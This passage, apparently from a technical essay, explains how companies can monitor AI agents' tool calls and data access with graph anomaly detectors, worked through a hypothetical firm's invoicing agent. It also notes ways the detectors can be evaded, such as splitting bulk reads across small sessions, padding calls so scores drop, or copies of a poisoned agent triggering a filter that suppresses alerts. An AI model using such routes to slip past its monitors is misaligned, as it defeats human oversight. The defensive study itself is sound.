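One solution is to draw an edge between agents whenever one passes work to another. The graph is then no longer bipartite, so an egonet can contain triangles. For example, if the invoicing agent passes a task to the reporting agent and both use the invoice table, the three nodes form a triangle, which a detector can count along with the edges. Alternatively, a team can keep the graph bipartite and label the reporting agent's edge with the requesting agent's name. This is simpler and still lets the team notice the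 first salary lookup made for the invoicing agent. Neither method records a hand-off through an unofficial channel, such as the message board that OpenAI's agents used.

### Access graphs and session graphs

The access graphs described so far have actors and resources as nodes and cover weeks of activity. A session graph covers one run, and each node is usually a single tool call. If the agent searches the invoice table three times, an access graph has one edge with a weight of 3, while a session graph has three nodes. The session graph keeps the order of the calls and can show data moving from one to another.

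In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) builds a graph of an agent's tool calls with two types of edge. One joins each call to the next. The other joins two calls when the later call's arguments contain text from the earlier call's response. The text counts as a match if it is the first 50 characters of the response, or any of its first five words that is longer than four characters. Each node carries either metadata, such as the tool's name and the length of the response, or a numerical summary of the text. Zavrak's detector scores a session only after the session has finished.

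Text matching is a rough guide to data flow. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026), which also builds graphs of tool calls, found that simple matching produced too many false links, for example when the same date appeared twice by coincidence. It therefore used a language model to check the links. Zavrak's rule can also miss real links, because it skips responses longer than 1,000 characters to avoid false matches. If Tarnfield's agent read a long list of suppliers and emailed it to a stranger, the rule would draw no data-flow edge. The edges also have no direction, so a session that reads a file and then sends an email has the same edge between those calls as one that sends the email first.

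*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) relies on the order in which an agent calls its tools. It needs only a gateway's record of each tool's inputs, outputs and place in the sequence. The system uses normal runs to sort the tools into levels, so that tools on one level lead to tools on the next. It then cuts each run into short units. In the paper's example of a clinic, a run that records symptoms, analyses them and contacts two departments becomes two units, one for each department. A language model summarises the units into rules, such as that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. The system flags a new run if it contains an unfamiliar unit or a familiar unit that breaks its rule.

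This suits an agent with a settled routine, such as one that always checks an invoice before entering it for payment. Clean training data is important because the system keeps the relations it has learned between tools when new runs arrive. One bad run in that data could lead the system to accept a harmful sequence from then on.

Zhan and colleagues combine the two approaches in AegisMCP. Its graph's nodes include agents, tool servers, tools, devices, files and outside addresses, and its edges include using a tool, installing a server and sending data out. AegisMCP builds a new graph every ten seconds but keeps each node's number the same, so it can link each node to its earlier interactions. For each session it also records features such as the number of steps and how soon a call was made after a new server was installed, but it doesn't store the text of calls.

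The paper treats an interaction as new again if it hasn't occurred for a set time, which is one way to handle the expiry problem. But its text defines an interaction by types, such as an agent using a tool, while its pseudocode appears to track individual nodes. Only the second approach would treat Tarnfield's payroll read as new merely because this agent had never used payroll. The pseudocode also scores only edges that the system has not seen before, so the 828 extra calls along a familiar edge might get no score.

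*Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph of a whole job shared by several agents, linking its steps with edges for order, delegation, data flow and messages. This graph needs more records than the other designs, including the agents' plans and the messages between them.

The graphs answer different questions:

| Graph | Question it can answer | Does it need the text of calls? |
|---|---|---|
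| Long-lived access graph | Does this agent normally use this resource, and this much? | Only to find the table or file |
| Zhan and colleagues | Is there a new or rare interaction in the last few seconds? | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Did the run follow a known routine, and did each step fit the one before? | Yes |
| Zavrak | Does the finished session look like an attack? | Yes, for data-flow edges |
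| Zhang and colleagues | Does a job shared between agents look like earlier harmless jobs? | Yes |

A thief could spread the 828 extra calls over 138 sessions of six searches each, so that every session graph would be small and only the day's total would look strange. But if the agent looked up one supplier's bank details and emailed them to a stranger, the access graph would gain just one call on each of two familiar edges, while a session graph could link the lookup to the email. Tarnfield can build both graphs from one log if it stores every call with the agent, user, session, table, time and response size, and keeps the text for as long as its privacy rules allow.

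## Comparing an agent's access with that of its peers

Once Tarnfield has an access graph, it can score the invoicing agent's three test days by comparing the agent with other actors over the same period. OddBall, the best-known method for comparing egonets, gives the bulk day a very high score, but it scores the payroll day about the same as a day with one invoice fewer than usual. Other methods start from the payroll database and compare the agent with that database's usual users. These methods suit this case much better, although they need more users than a small company has.

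### How OddBall scores a node

OddBall looks for strange nodes in a large graph without needing any examples of known misbehaviour. Akoglu (2012), in *Mining and Modeling Real-world Networks*, describes how it works. The method starts by measuring five features of every node's egonet:

- $N$ is the number of neighbours.
- $E$ is the number of edges.
- $W$ is the total weight of those edges.
- $\lambda$ is the principal eigenvalue of the egonet's weighted adjacency matrix, a table of which nodes share an edge and how heavy it is. For a given total weight, $\lambda$ tends to be larger when one edge carries most of it.
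- $S$ is the number of neighbours that have no other connection in the whole graph.

Akoglu tried about a dozen features and kept these because most nodes in real graphs follow power laws when the features are plotted in pairs. A power law, $y = Cx^\theta$, appears as a straight line on logarithmic axes. To fit the line, OddBall sorts the nodes into bins by $x$, takes the median $y$ in each bin and draws the best line through the medians. Because it uses medians, a few extreme nodes have little effect on the line.

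| Features compared | Law | Exponents found | What stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges and neighbours | $E \propto N^\alpha$ | 1.10 to 1.66 | Neighbours that are nearly all connected to each other, or hardly at all |
| Weight and edges | $W \propto E^\beta$ | Up to 1.29 | Unusually heavy use for the number of edges |
| Eigenvalue and weight | $\lambda \propto W^\gamma$ | 0.53 to 0.98 | One edge that outweighs the rest |
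| Isolated neighbours and all neighbours | None stated | None stated | A hub whose neighbours connect to nothing else |

If nobody's contacts knew each other, $\alpha$ would be 1, and if everyone's contacts all knew each other, it would be about 2. The exponent for emails at the energy company Enron was 1.36, so doubling a person's contacts multiplies the edges in their egonet by about 2.6. For the eigenvalue, an exponent near 0.5 means the edges have similar weights, and one near 1 means a single edge has most of the weight.

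A node's score depends on its distance from the fitted line:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\max(y,\ Cx^\theta)}{\min(y,\ Cx^\theta)} \times \log\left(|y - Cx^\theta| + 1\right)$$

The fraction measures how many times too high or too low the node is. The logarithm accounts for the absolute size of the gap, so doubling a large number raises the score more than doubling a small one. With natural logarithms, an actor that makes 20 calls where the law predicts 10 scores 4.8, while one that makes 20,000 where the law predicts 10,000 scores 18.4. A node exactly on the line scores 0.

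This score misses nodes that are far from all the others but still close to the line. OddBall therefore adds a second score, the local outlier factor, which is high when a node has more empty space around it than its nearest neighbours on the plot do. It divides each score by the highest value any node received and adds the two results. As a result, a single extreme actor, such as a backup program that copies everything nightly, can shrink every other actor's combined score.

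### What OddBall found

In the Enron emails, comparing edges with neighbours gave the highest score to Kenneth Lay, the chief executive at the centre of the company's 2001 scandal. None of his more than 1,000 contacts had emailed each other. This may reflect his job more than any fraud, since a chief executive hears from many people who have no reason to write to one another. In a graph of internet networks, the top outliers were Verizon, Sprint and AT&T, which stood out because they are large providers.

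The graphs of political donations are closer to an access graph because they are bipartite, with donors on one side and recipients on the other. One of the heaviest edges, worth about $87 million, ran from the Democratic National Committee to George W. Bush. The committee had spent the money opposing Bush, which the edge's weight could not show. Another outlier, the committee Bush-Cheney '04, appeared in the data twice under different identifiers. An agent with two accounts could likewise appear twice in an access graph.

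OddBall also flagged a researcher who had published 40 papers at one conference and none anywhere else. Many AI agents are similarly specialised, so a method that treats specialisation as anomalous will keep flagging them.

Akoglu judged the results by whether a person would agree that the flagged nodes were strange or extreme. That is a reasonable way to explore a graph, but it gives a security team no estimate of how many bad actors the method misses.

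### An agent's egonet is always a star

Every egonet in a bipartite graph is a star, so its number of edges always equals its number of neighbours. The invoicing agent has six of each on an ordinary day and seven on the payroll day, so both points lie on the line $E = N$. Akoglu calls the comparison of edges with neighbours "irrelevant for bipartite graphs" for the same reason.

Counting isolated neighbours still works, because $S$ is then the number of resources that no other actor uses. This could reveal an agent that has set up private storage. Reading payroll doesn't change $S$, though, because other people already use it.

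The eigenvalue also becomes much simpler. An eigenvector gives each node a value such that multiplying by the matrix only rescales those values by $\lambda$. If the agent has the value $h$, and resource $i$ has the value $x_i$ and an edge of weight $w_i$, then

$$\lambda h = \sum_i w_i x_i \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda x_i = w_i h$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

$$\lambda = \sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots + w_N^2}$$

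On the ordinary day, $\lambda$ is the square root of 40² + 12² + 8² + 6² + 4² + 2², or 43.17. One payroll read adds 1² under the root, raising it to 43.19. Given the total number of calls, $\lambda$ adds only a measure of how concentrated they are. The ratio $\lambda/W$ would be 0.41 if the agent divided its calls equally among six resources, and 1 if it made them all to one. It is 0.60 on the ordinary day, 0.59 on the payroll day and 0.96 on the bulk day.

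Adding edges between agents would restore triangles to the graph, but a company with two or three agents would have far too few triangles to fit a law to.

### OddBall on the three test days

The main test is therefore the comparison of weight with edges. Suppose Tarnfield fits the law $W = 10E^{1.1}$ to its actors' daily use. The law is invented, but its exponent is close to the 1.09 that Akoglu found for candidates in one of the donation graphs.

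| Day | Resources used | Calls made | Calls given by the law | Score | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 | 72 | 71.8 | 0.2 | 43.2 |
| Bulk | 6 | 900 | 71.8 | 84 | 868.2 |
| Payroll | 7 | 73 | 85.0 | 3.0 | 43.2 |

The bulk day stands out clearly. The payroll day stands out less, but its score of 85.0/73 × ln(12.0 + 1), or about 3.0, is still higher than the ordinary day's.

But on a harmless day with five invoices instead of six, the agent makes about 60 calls to the same six resources and also scores 3.0. A day with seven invoices gets the same score. A threshold low enough to catch the payroll read would therefore produce an alert nearly every time the number of invoices changed.

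The payroll day gets its score because the agent made slightly fewer calls than the law gives for an actor with seven resources. The score would be the same if the seventh resource were something non-sensitive, such as the canteen menu, instead of payroll. If the agent read payroll 13 times instead of once, its total would rise to 85 calls, almost exactly what the law gives, and the score would fall to 0.04, making the day look more normal.

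An agent that explored widely could also stay close to the line. If it made 900 calls across 60 resources, it would score only 1.5, because the law predicts 904 calls for that many resources. The local outlier factor could help, because no other actor at Tarnfield would access close to 60 resources.

Comparing agents with employees creates another problem. An agent whose normal job takes 900 calls a day to six resources would score 84 every day. Tarnfield would have to ignore that score, and a thief could then exploit that habit. For judging volume, an agent's own history is usually a better baseline than other actors' behaviour.

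OddBall's features therefore help find bulk activity but are almost useless for detecting a single sensitive read. Some evidence suggests that scores that ignore volume can work better for human users. An Indiana University technical report, *Insider Threat Event Detection in User-System Interactions*, describes a graph method that outperformed volume-based statistics, although the method found patterns of high-risk behaviour, not confirmed insider attacks.

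### Who normally uses the resource

OddBall looks only one step from each node, because Akoglu found that larger neighbourhoods took longer to compute and revealed nothing more useful. In an access graph, one step from the invoicing agent reaches payroll but not the people who normally use it, who are two steps away. Those people are the best clue to whether the agent belongs among them.

Suppose Tarnfield also employs Dina, a payroll manager. Leaving out mail, which everybody uses, and treating the invoice database as one resource, the graph before the payroll day looks like this:

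| Actor | Resources |
|---|---|
| Ana | Invoice database |
| Ben | Invoice database, payroll |
| Chloe | Code repository |
| Dina | Payroll, personnel files |
| Invoicing agent | Invoice database |

Random walks through the graph can measure how close two actors are. Sun and colleagues applied this method to bipartite graphs in 2005, as Akoglu notes. A walk that starts at the invoicing agent goes to the invoice database, then with equal chances to Ana, to Ben or back to the agent. It can reach Dina only through Ben and payroll, and it can never reach Chloe. If the walk also returns to its starting point occasionally, it spends most of its time at nodes close to the agent, and the share of time at each node measures closeness. A resource is then unusual if its users are far from each other. In a graph of authors and papers, the same method can pick out people who write across unrelated fields,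 which is unusual but gives little reason for suspicion.

Another approach is to calculate the average similarity between a resource's users, then recalculate it with each user removed in turn. If removing one user raises the average a lot, that user is unlike the others. This can work well for a resource with many similar users. It works less well in a setting such as a hospital, where doctors, nurses and billing clerks open the same patient's record but otherwise have little in common.

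It also fails at Tarnfield. Similarity here is the number of resources two actors share, divided by the square root of the product of how many each uses. After the agent reads payroll, it uses the same resources as Ben, so their similarity is 1. Each has a similarity of 1/2 to Dina, so the average for the three pairs is 2/3. Removing the agent lowers the average to 1/2, and removing Dina raises it to 1. The method would therefore identify Dina, the payroll manager, as the intruder.

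### Distance to the nearest earlier user

Modell, Larson and colleagues (2022), in *A Graph Embedding Approach to User Behavior Anomaly Detection*, tested a more careful version on Microsoft's own staff. They recorded who used which SharePoint sites, where teams share documents, and scored each access in five steps:

1. Make a table with a row for each user and a column for each site, and mark every site the user has visited.
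2. Reduce the weight of very active users and very popular sites, which would otherwise dominate.
3. Compress each user's row into 12 numbers with a standard technique, singular value decomposition, so that users of similar sites get similar numbers. The numbers are coordinates that place the user at a point in a 12-dimensional space.
4. Rescale each user's numbers so that every point is the same distance from the centre. This removes the effect of how active the user is and leaves only which sites the user tends to visit.
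5. When somebody visits a site, measure the distance from that person's point to the nearest person who visited the site before.

A repeat visit scores 0, because the user is their own nearest earlier visitor. Two people with completely unrelated habits are about 1.41 (the square root of 2) apart. One of the high-scoring visits that Modell and colleagues show has a score of 1.419, so that visitor had essentially nothing in common with any earlier visitor.

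Removing activity levels is useful for AI agents because an agent and a clerk can then be close together even if the agent makes a hundred times as many calls.

The test covered 42,643 users and 29,279 sites. After 28 days of training, the researchers scored nearly 6 million accesses over the next 28 days and updated the users' positions daily. About 82% of the accesses were repeats, and the other 1.07 million or so were first visits. A rule that flagged every first visit would have raised around 38,000 alerts a day. A threshold of 0.75 cut the total to 19,368 over the four weeks, or about 690 a day, which is still too many for most teams to read.

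It's harder to say whether those 690 were the right ones. The researchers had no confirmed attacks to test against, so they substituted visits to a site that nobody else in the user's part of the company had visited before. These visits usually scored high, which is good evidence that the method can recover who works with whom from access records alone. The test doesn't show that the method finds people stealing data, since most people who visit another department's site presumably have a legitimate reason.

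A simplified version of the score works for Tarnfield. It skips the reweighting and compression and gives each actor a point based directly on its list of resources. Before the payroll day, the agent uses only the invoice database and Ben uses that and payroll, so the cosine of the angle between their points is $1/\sqrt{2}$. The distance is

$$\sqrt{2 - 2 \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}} \approx 0.77$$

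Ben is the nearest earlier user of payroll, so the agent scores 0.77 for reading it. If the agent opened the code repository, where the only earlier user is Chloe, it would score 1.41.

Payroll should arguably score just as high. It scores lower because Ben has also used it, though his access may be only a forgotten permission. If Dina were the only earlier user, the agent's read would score 1.41 as well. One stale permission can therefore make a sensitive resource look more normal for everyone who works like the person holding it. As a partial fix, Modell and colleagues suggest measuring the distance to the second-nearest or a later user instead of the nearest. Dina is the second-nearest user here, so the score is again 1.41.

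The method misses heavy use of a resource the agent has used before, which is the opposite of OddBall's weakness. On the bulk day, the agent copies the whole invoice table, but all 868 calls to it score 0. Tarnfield therefore still needs its check on volume.

### Adding what the company knows about the user

Google takes the comparison further with Facade, which it has used since 2018 to detect misuse by insiders. In *Facade*, Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) explain that counting accesses catches only blatant thefts, and only after they happen, but one stolen chip design can do great damage. Facade therefore scores individual accesses to documents, database tables and internal websites.

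Facade describes a resource by the people who have used it before. It describes an employee by role, team, projects and interactions such as meetings. Neural networks turn each description into a list of numbers, and the score is the distance between the two lists. The researchers trained the networks using only ordinary logs, which they assumed were almost entirely harmless, and created mismatches between people and resources to stand in for attacks. Because the system relies on descriptions instead of names, it can score employees and documents that were not in the training data.

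In tests that mixed simulated attacks with Google's real activity, the false positive rate for single accesses was as low as 0.0003%. At 10 million events a day, that would mean 30 false alarms daily, compared with 10,000 at 0.1%. Kantchelian and colleagues accept that such a strict threshold misses more attacks.

Facade covers only human identities, and two parts of its design would need rethinking for agents, because an agent doesn't attend meetings or belong to a team in the usual sense. A company could describe an agent by its owner, its assigned task and the people it works for, but Google's results don't show how well that would work.

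The other part is a filter that drops a high-scoring access when several people with similar colleagues use similar resources at about the same time. If the whole sales team opens a new folder on Monday, there is probably a good reason. The filter is safe if compromising several employees is much harder than compromising one. Compromising several copies of one agent is often not much harder, because they run the same instructions and may read the same poisoned document. If fifty copies open payroll on the same morning, a security team should worry more than if one does, but the filter could remove all fifty alerts.

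### Finding peers for an agent

Tarnfield has one invoicing agent. Its peers could be employees, copies of the agent, or similar agents elsewhere, though none of these is a perfect match.

Ana does much the same work as the agent, so her list of resources is a sensible guide to what it should need, but her working hours and number of lookups are not. If Tarnfield ran several copies of the agent, it could compare them and notice when one behaved differently, but the comparison would not reveal a bad instruction that reached all of them.

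The company that sells the agent might be able to compare installations across hundreds of customers, a large group with the same job, if those customers agreed to share their access records. But the more installations an intruder abuses at once, the more normal the abuse looks in such a comparison. In the Drift thefts, for example, one intruder used stolen tokens against many companies during the same few days.

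The number of peers greatly affects how surprising an agent's access is. Suppose none of an agent's peers has ever used payroll. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from few observations, gives a chance of $1/(n+2)$ that the next comparable agent will use it, where $n$ is the number of peers. With three peers the chance is 1 in 5, so an agent that opens payroll is not very surprising, but with 50 peers it is 1 in 52. This estimate assumes that the peers are independent. The company learns little more from fifty copies with the same instructions and the same type of work than from one.

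When an agent has no good peers, a company can compare resources instead. The patent application *NETWORK ACCESS ANOMALY DETECTION VIA GRAPH EMBEDDING* (2023) covers scores based on the distance between resources as well as between users. Tarnfield could compare payroll's users with those of the invoice database, which the agent already uses. Only Ben uses both, and the simplified distance between them is 1.09. The distance between the invoice database and the code repository, which share no users, is 1.41. This method doesn't require a second agent, but enough people must use each resource.

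Published results help little in choosing between these options. *A Survey of Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks for Cybersecurity Anomaly Detection* (2025) cautions that results for insider detection depend heavily on the version of the dataset, the group of users and the period over which researchers add up activity. A threshold that works for Microsoft's employees may therefore be wrong for another company's, and there is even less reason to expect it to work for agents.

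Tarnfield is too small for most of these methods. Modell and colleagues left out sites with fewer than five users, and payroll has two. Tarnfield would do better to keep its simple alert for first use and add the names of the resource's earlier users. Whoever reads the alert would see that only Ben and Dina use payroll, could ask Dina whether the invoicing agent should be using it, and might also find out why Ben still has access.

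## Comparing an agent's access with its own past

Tarnfield has no good peers for its invoicing agent, but it has months of the agent's own logs. An own-history baseline works well for an agent that does the same job every day, and much less well for one whose job is to look in new places. Suppose Tarnfield also runs a research agent that looks for new suppliers and makes 12 new edges on an average day, mostly to websites. The invoicing agent makes one every ten days on average. All Tarnfield figures here are invented.

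### Counting edges with a scan statistic

A scan statistic is the largest value of some measure over all the small regions of a data set. Priebe, Conroy and colleagues (2005), in *Scan Statistics on Enron Graphs*, used one to look for bursts of email at Enron, where each region was the neighbourhood of one node. The calculation for a time window has three steps:

1. Count the edges in every node's egonet. For node $v$ in window $t$, call this count $\Psi_t(v)$.
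2. Subtract the mean $\mu_t(v)$ of that node's counts in recent windows, and divide by their standard deviation $\sigma_t(v)$.
3. Take the largest result in the graph.

$$M_t = \max_v \frac{\Psi_t(v) - \mu_t(v)}{\max(\sigma_t(v),\ 1)}$$

The 1 in the denominator is for very regular nodes. If an agent used exactly six resources every day, its standard deviation would be 0, and without the 1 the score would be undefined.

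Step 2 makes this an own-history method. *Locality statistics for anomaly detection in time series of graphs* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2013) explains that without this step, a quiet person who suddenly wrote far more email would go unnoticed next to a talkative one who always writes more. An optional last step compares $M_t$ with its own recent values, because in a large network someone behaves unusually every week.

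Tarnfield wants to know about one agent, so it can stop after step 2. Suppose the invoicing agent used six resources on 18 of the past 20 days and seven on the other two, when an odd invoice needed an extra table. The mean is 6.1 and the standard deviation is 0.31. On the payroll day the agent uses seven resources, which scores 0.9 with the standard deviation floored at 1, or 2.9 without the floor. Neither score distinguishes that day from the two harmless days, which had the same count. If the agent reads payroll on a day when no invoice needs the tax-code table, it uses six resources as usual and the count doesn't change.

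Wang and colleagues also study a version that would detect this swap. It counts how many of the edges in the node's neighbourhood today existed in each earlier window. On the swap day the agent has six edges, but only five of them existed on earlier days, so this version shows a gap of 1 where the plain count shows none. In their mathematical model, neither version is always better when the score counts only a node's own edges, which are the only edges in an agent's star.

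Widening the neighbourhood to include the other users of the agent's resources doesn't help either. If Ben and Dina also used payroll that day, the agent's read adds three edges, its own and one for each of them. If the agent opens a canteen menu that 40 people have read, it adds 41. The score would rise more for the menu than for payroll, even though the menu matters less.

### Comparing patterns with a behaviour vector

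A vector, or list of numbers, can describe a day in more detail than one count. Akoglu, whose thesis also describes OddBall, uses vectors to find days when a whole network changes. The data came from a phone network in India, with more than 2 million users and 50 million text messages over six months. For each user, Akoglu measured 12 features of the egonet, including the number of contacts, messages received and triangles. The method then handles one feature at a time:

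1. Take every user's daily values over seven days.
2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of users.
3. Find the principal eigenvector $u$ of this table of correlations. It has one entry per user, which is larger for users whose activity rose and fell with most other people's.
4. Average the vectors from the previous five windows to get a typical vector $r$.
5. With both vectors scaled to length 1, calculate $Z = 1 - u^T r$, where $u^T r$ is the sum of the products of matching entries.

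$Z$ is 0 if the pattern is the same as before and 1 if the two vectors have nothing in common. For messages received, the biggest jumps in $Z$ came around Christmas, New Year and a Hindu new year in April. To find which users caused the jumps, Akoglu compared each user's entry with its typical value. Of the five users who had changed most on 26 December, three had gone silent and two had started receiving messages.

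This method detects changes across many nodes, and a single agent hardly affects the result. In a company of 50 actors whose weeks all followed the same pattern, $Z$ would be only 0.01 if one of them departed from that pattern completely.

Tarnfield could borrow the formula and apply it to one agent, with an entry for each resource in place of each user. The result depends heavily on what the entries are. Compared with a typical day, the test days score as follows:

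| Entries in the vector | Ordinary day | Bulk day | Payroll day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of calls to each resource | 0 | 0.067 | 0.0003 |
| 1 if the agent used the resource, 0 if not | 0 | 0 | 0.074 |

The 40 daily calls to the invoice table dominate the first version, so one payroll read barely changes the score. The read scores higher in the second version, but a harmless day on which the agent skips the tax-code table scores 0.087. Both versions count a missing resource and an unfamiliar one as the same kind of difference, though only the unfamiliar one is a security concern.

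### A separate model for every edge

*Scan statistics for the online detection of locally anomalous subgraphs* (Neil, 2011) describes a more detailed approach used at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which each edge joins two computers and has its own model. The simplest model marks each minute as active or inactive. It learns from past activity how likely an active minute is to follow an inactive one, and how likely an inactive minute is to follow an active one.

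To score a half-hour window, Neil compares how well the past explains the activity on an edge with how well the best alternative does:

$$\lambda = -2 \ln \frac{L(\hat\theta)}{\max_{\theta} L(\theta)}$$

Here $L(\hat\theta)$ is the likelihood of the observed activity under the edge's past behaviour, and the denominator is the likelihood of that activity under the best-fitting alternative. Neil tests only for increases, because an intruder's traffic adds to the normal traffic. An edge whose activity has dropped therefore scores 0.

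The arithmetic is easiest with the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur in a period if they happen independently at a steady average rate. With a mean of $\mu$, the probability of exactly $x$ events is $e^{-\mu}\mu^x/x!$. The best-fitting alternative has a mean equal to the observed count, so for a count above $\mu$ the score is

$$\lambda = 2\left[x \ln\frac{x}{\mu} - (x - \mu)\right]$$

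If the invoicing agent makes 20 calls to the tax-code table instead of its usual 2, that edge scores 56. The agent's total for the day rises only from 72 to 90, which scores 4.2. Modelling edges separately therefore makes the change easier to detect. An older Los Alamos system added up all the traffic leaving each computer, so a change on one quiet edge could easily be missed.

Neil then adds the scores of neighbouring edges, which assumes that the edges vary independently. One such group of edges is a star, made up of all the edges leaving one node, which is suited to detecting an intruder who tries many machines from one computer. A node with 60 edges will usually have a higher total than one with six, so Neil compares each total with the same node's earlier totals and calculates how often a total that high would normally occur.

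The other way is to follow a path, in which each edge starts where the last one ended, as when an intruder moves from machine to machine. *Bayesian anomaly detection methods for social networks*, an earlier paper on phone calls, also models each pair of nodes, but it tests the pairs one at a time before looking for a larger pattern. Neil objects that testing edges first can miss a path in which an ordinary edge connects two unusual ones.

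In a bipartite access graph, no path is longer than one edge, because resources don't call anything. Paths become useful if the graph also records hand-offs between agents. Suppose the invoicing agent normally sends the reporting agent 2 requests a day, and the reporting agent makes 10 salary lookups. One day there are 6 requests and 18 lookups. A count at least that high would occur about one day in 60 for the requests and one day in 70 for the lookups. If the two counts were independent, both would be that high on about one day in 4,200. But they aren't independent, because more requests lead to more lookups. A path score that assumes independence would therefore identify the right pair of edges but overstate how unusual the day was.

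Some edges also have too little history for a model of their own. Of the 558,785 edges that Neil recorded in 30 days, 55% were active in less than one minute a day on average. Neil used a single model for all of these and based it on the 1,000 busiest of them, so that it would not raise an alarm every time an edge was briefly active.

### Why a new edge needs a different model

An edge model can't score the payroll read because the agent has never used payroll. There is no past rate to compare with, and putting $\mu = 0$ into the Poisson formula means dividing by zero. In Neil's test on real traffic, new edges could link other edges into a path but added nothing to its score. Giving every new edge the same average model isn't much better, because a new server is busy from its first day, while a new desktop computer usually isn't.

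The actor and the resource do have histories, however, even if the edge between them has none. Neil (2015) combines the two in a patent, *Using new edges for anomaly detection in computer networks*. If $P_{xy}$ is the probability that actor $x$ makes a new edge to resource $y$ in a given window, the model is

$$\ln\frac{P_{xy}}{1 - P_{xy}} = \alpha + \beta_x + \gamma_y$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. On the right, $\alpha$ reflects how often new edges appear anywhere in the network, $\beta_x$ how readily this actor makes them, and $\gamma_y$ how readily this resource receives them. To estimate these numbers, a team splits its old logs in two. It uses the earlier part to identify existing edges and the later part to find which actors made new ones and to which resources.

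With an invented $\alpha$ of −7, the daily probabilities at Tarnfield might look like this:

| | Payroll ($\gamma = -1$) | Popular price list ($\gamma = 3$) |
|---|---|---|
| Invoicing agent ($\beta = -2$) | 0.00005 | 0.0025 |
| Research agent ($\beta = 4$) | 0.018 | 0.5 |

The research agent is about 400 times as likely as the invoicing agent to make the same payroll read. The price list is a likely new edge for the research agent on any day.

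The model has no term for whether the resource is relevant to the agent's work. Payroll and an equally little-used table of tax rates would get the same probability, although only the tax table is relevant to invoices. Metelli, in *New edge activity and anomaly detection in a large computer network*, therefore models the rate of new edges together with the similarity between clients and servers. Metelli and Heard (2019), in *On Bayesian new edge prediction and anomaly detection in computer networks*, develop the same idea. Modelling similarity relies on some of the peer comparison that Tarnfield is too small for, and even without it, payroll's $\gamma$ would be unreliable because it would be estimated from only two earlier users.

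### How many new edges are too many

A simpler test uses only the rate at which an agent forms new edges. Metelli and Heard note in *Modelling new edge formation in a computer network through Bayesian variable selection* that a compromised computer tends to contact many servers it has never visited, either to spread malicious software or because an intruder is exploring. So a team can count an agent's new edges each day and ask how often its normal rate would produce that many.

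For the invoicing agent, which makes 0.1 new edges a day, the Poisson probability of three or more in one day is

$$1 - e^{-0.1}\left(1 + 0.1 + \frac{0.1^2}{2}\right) \approx 0.00015$$

That is about once in 18 years, so three new edges in a day would be a very good reason to check the logs. For the research agent, three more than the usual 12 makes 15, and the probability of 15 or more is about 0.23, so this happens almost one day in four when nothing is wrong. The research agent would need 27 new edges in a day to be as unusual as the invoicing agent with three.

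Another way to see the difference is to ask what an intruder would do. Grana, Wolpert and colleagues (2016), in *A Likelihood Ratio Detector for Identifying Within-Perimeter Computer Network Attacks*, argue that detectors raise many false alarms because they model only normal behaviour, and they add a model of the attacker. Suppose an intruder adds three new edges a day on average, and one day in 1,000 has an intruder. The calculation then compares the probability of today's count with and without one:

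| | Invoicing agent | Research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Usual new edges a day | 0.1 | 12 |
| New edges today | 3 | 15 |
| Probability of at least that many on a harmless day | 0.00015 | 0.23 |
| How many times as probable today's count is with an intruder | 1,483 | 1.4 |
| Chance that there is an intruder today | 60% | 0.14% |

The test works well for narrow agents but poorly for exploratory ones, even when the intruder does the same thing. A longer history wouldn't fix this, because it would improve the estimate of the research agent's average of 12 a day without reducing the daily variation around it.

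A rate of 12 is plausible. *Mutually exciting point process graphs for modelling dynamic networks* describes 173 computers in a university mathematics department that connected to web servers along 156,186 different edges in three weeks. That is an average of 43 new edges per computer per day, although the figure is inflated because every edge counts as new at the start of the record.

Even for the invoicing agent, the test would miss the payroll read. That day has only one new edge, and the probability of at least one new edge in a day is 0.095, or about one day in ten. Tarnfield's simple alert for first use would catch the read, but it would produce about 36 alerts a year for this agent and more than 4,000 for the research agent.

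The figure of 0.00015 is also a best case, partly because the rate is an estimate. If Tarnfield saw three new edges in a 30-day trial, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.02 to 0.29 a day. At 0.29, three new edges in one day would happen about once in 300 days instead of once in 18 years.

The more serious problem is that the Poisson distribution assumes independent events, but new edges often arrive together. *Mutually exciting point process graphs for modelling dynamic networks* (2021) lists bursts among the complications of working with computer networks. Suppose that once every 30 days the invoicing agent meets a new type of invoice and needs three new tables to process it. Its average is still 0.1 new edges a day, but it now has a day with three new edges every month. Harmless software can also cause surprises, and *Model-based clustering and new edge modelling in large computer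 networks*, by Metelli and Heard, gives automated update requests as an example.

A partial remedy, described in Neil's patent, is to calculate the scores for a past period and set the threshold so that it would have produced, say, one alarm a week. This doesn't require the Poisson assumption to be right. But a few months of logs are not enough to check a threshold meant to produce one alarm every 18 years.

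### Measuring surprise from the resource's side

In *Network-wide anomaly detection via the Dirichlet process*, Heard and Rubin-Delanchy had the same problem as with the research agent, in data from Los Alamos. During a security exercise, hired attackers used a computer that connected to 534 others. Monitoring its outgoing connections would not have helped much, because it looked like a machine that contacts many others. They therefore measured how surprising each connection was for the computer that received it.

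If a resource has had $n$ uses, of which $n_x$ were by actor $x$, their model gives the probability that the next use will be by $x$ as

$$\frac{d/K + n_x}{d + n}$$

where $K$ is the number of actors in the network and $d$ is the number of different actors that use the resource. The $d/K$ gives actors that have never used it a small chance, and a larger one if the resource has many different users. The score for a use is a p-value, the total probability of all actors at least as unlikely as the one that turned up. A low value means a surprising visitor.

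Suppose Tarnfield has 50 actors, and payroll has been used 200 times, always by Ben or Dina. Each of the other 48 actors has a probability of 0.04/202, so a read by any of them gets a p-value of 48 × 0.04/202, or about 0.0095. A first-time user of a price list with 120 uses by 30 actors gets 0.08. The p-value doesn't depend on how many other new edges the user made that day, so the research agent's usual exploring can't make a payroll read look less unusual.

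Adding up the scores creates problems. To rank whole computers, Heard and Rubin-Delanchy combine the p-values for all of a computer's edges with Fisher's method, which sums $-2\ln p$. The busy computer ranked fifth out of 16,230, but two others from the exercise ranked below 5,000th. For an exploratory agent, the sum can be too high or too low.

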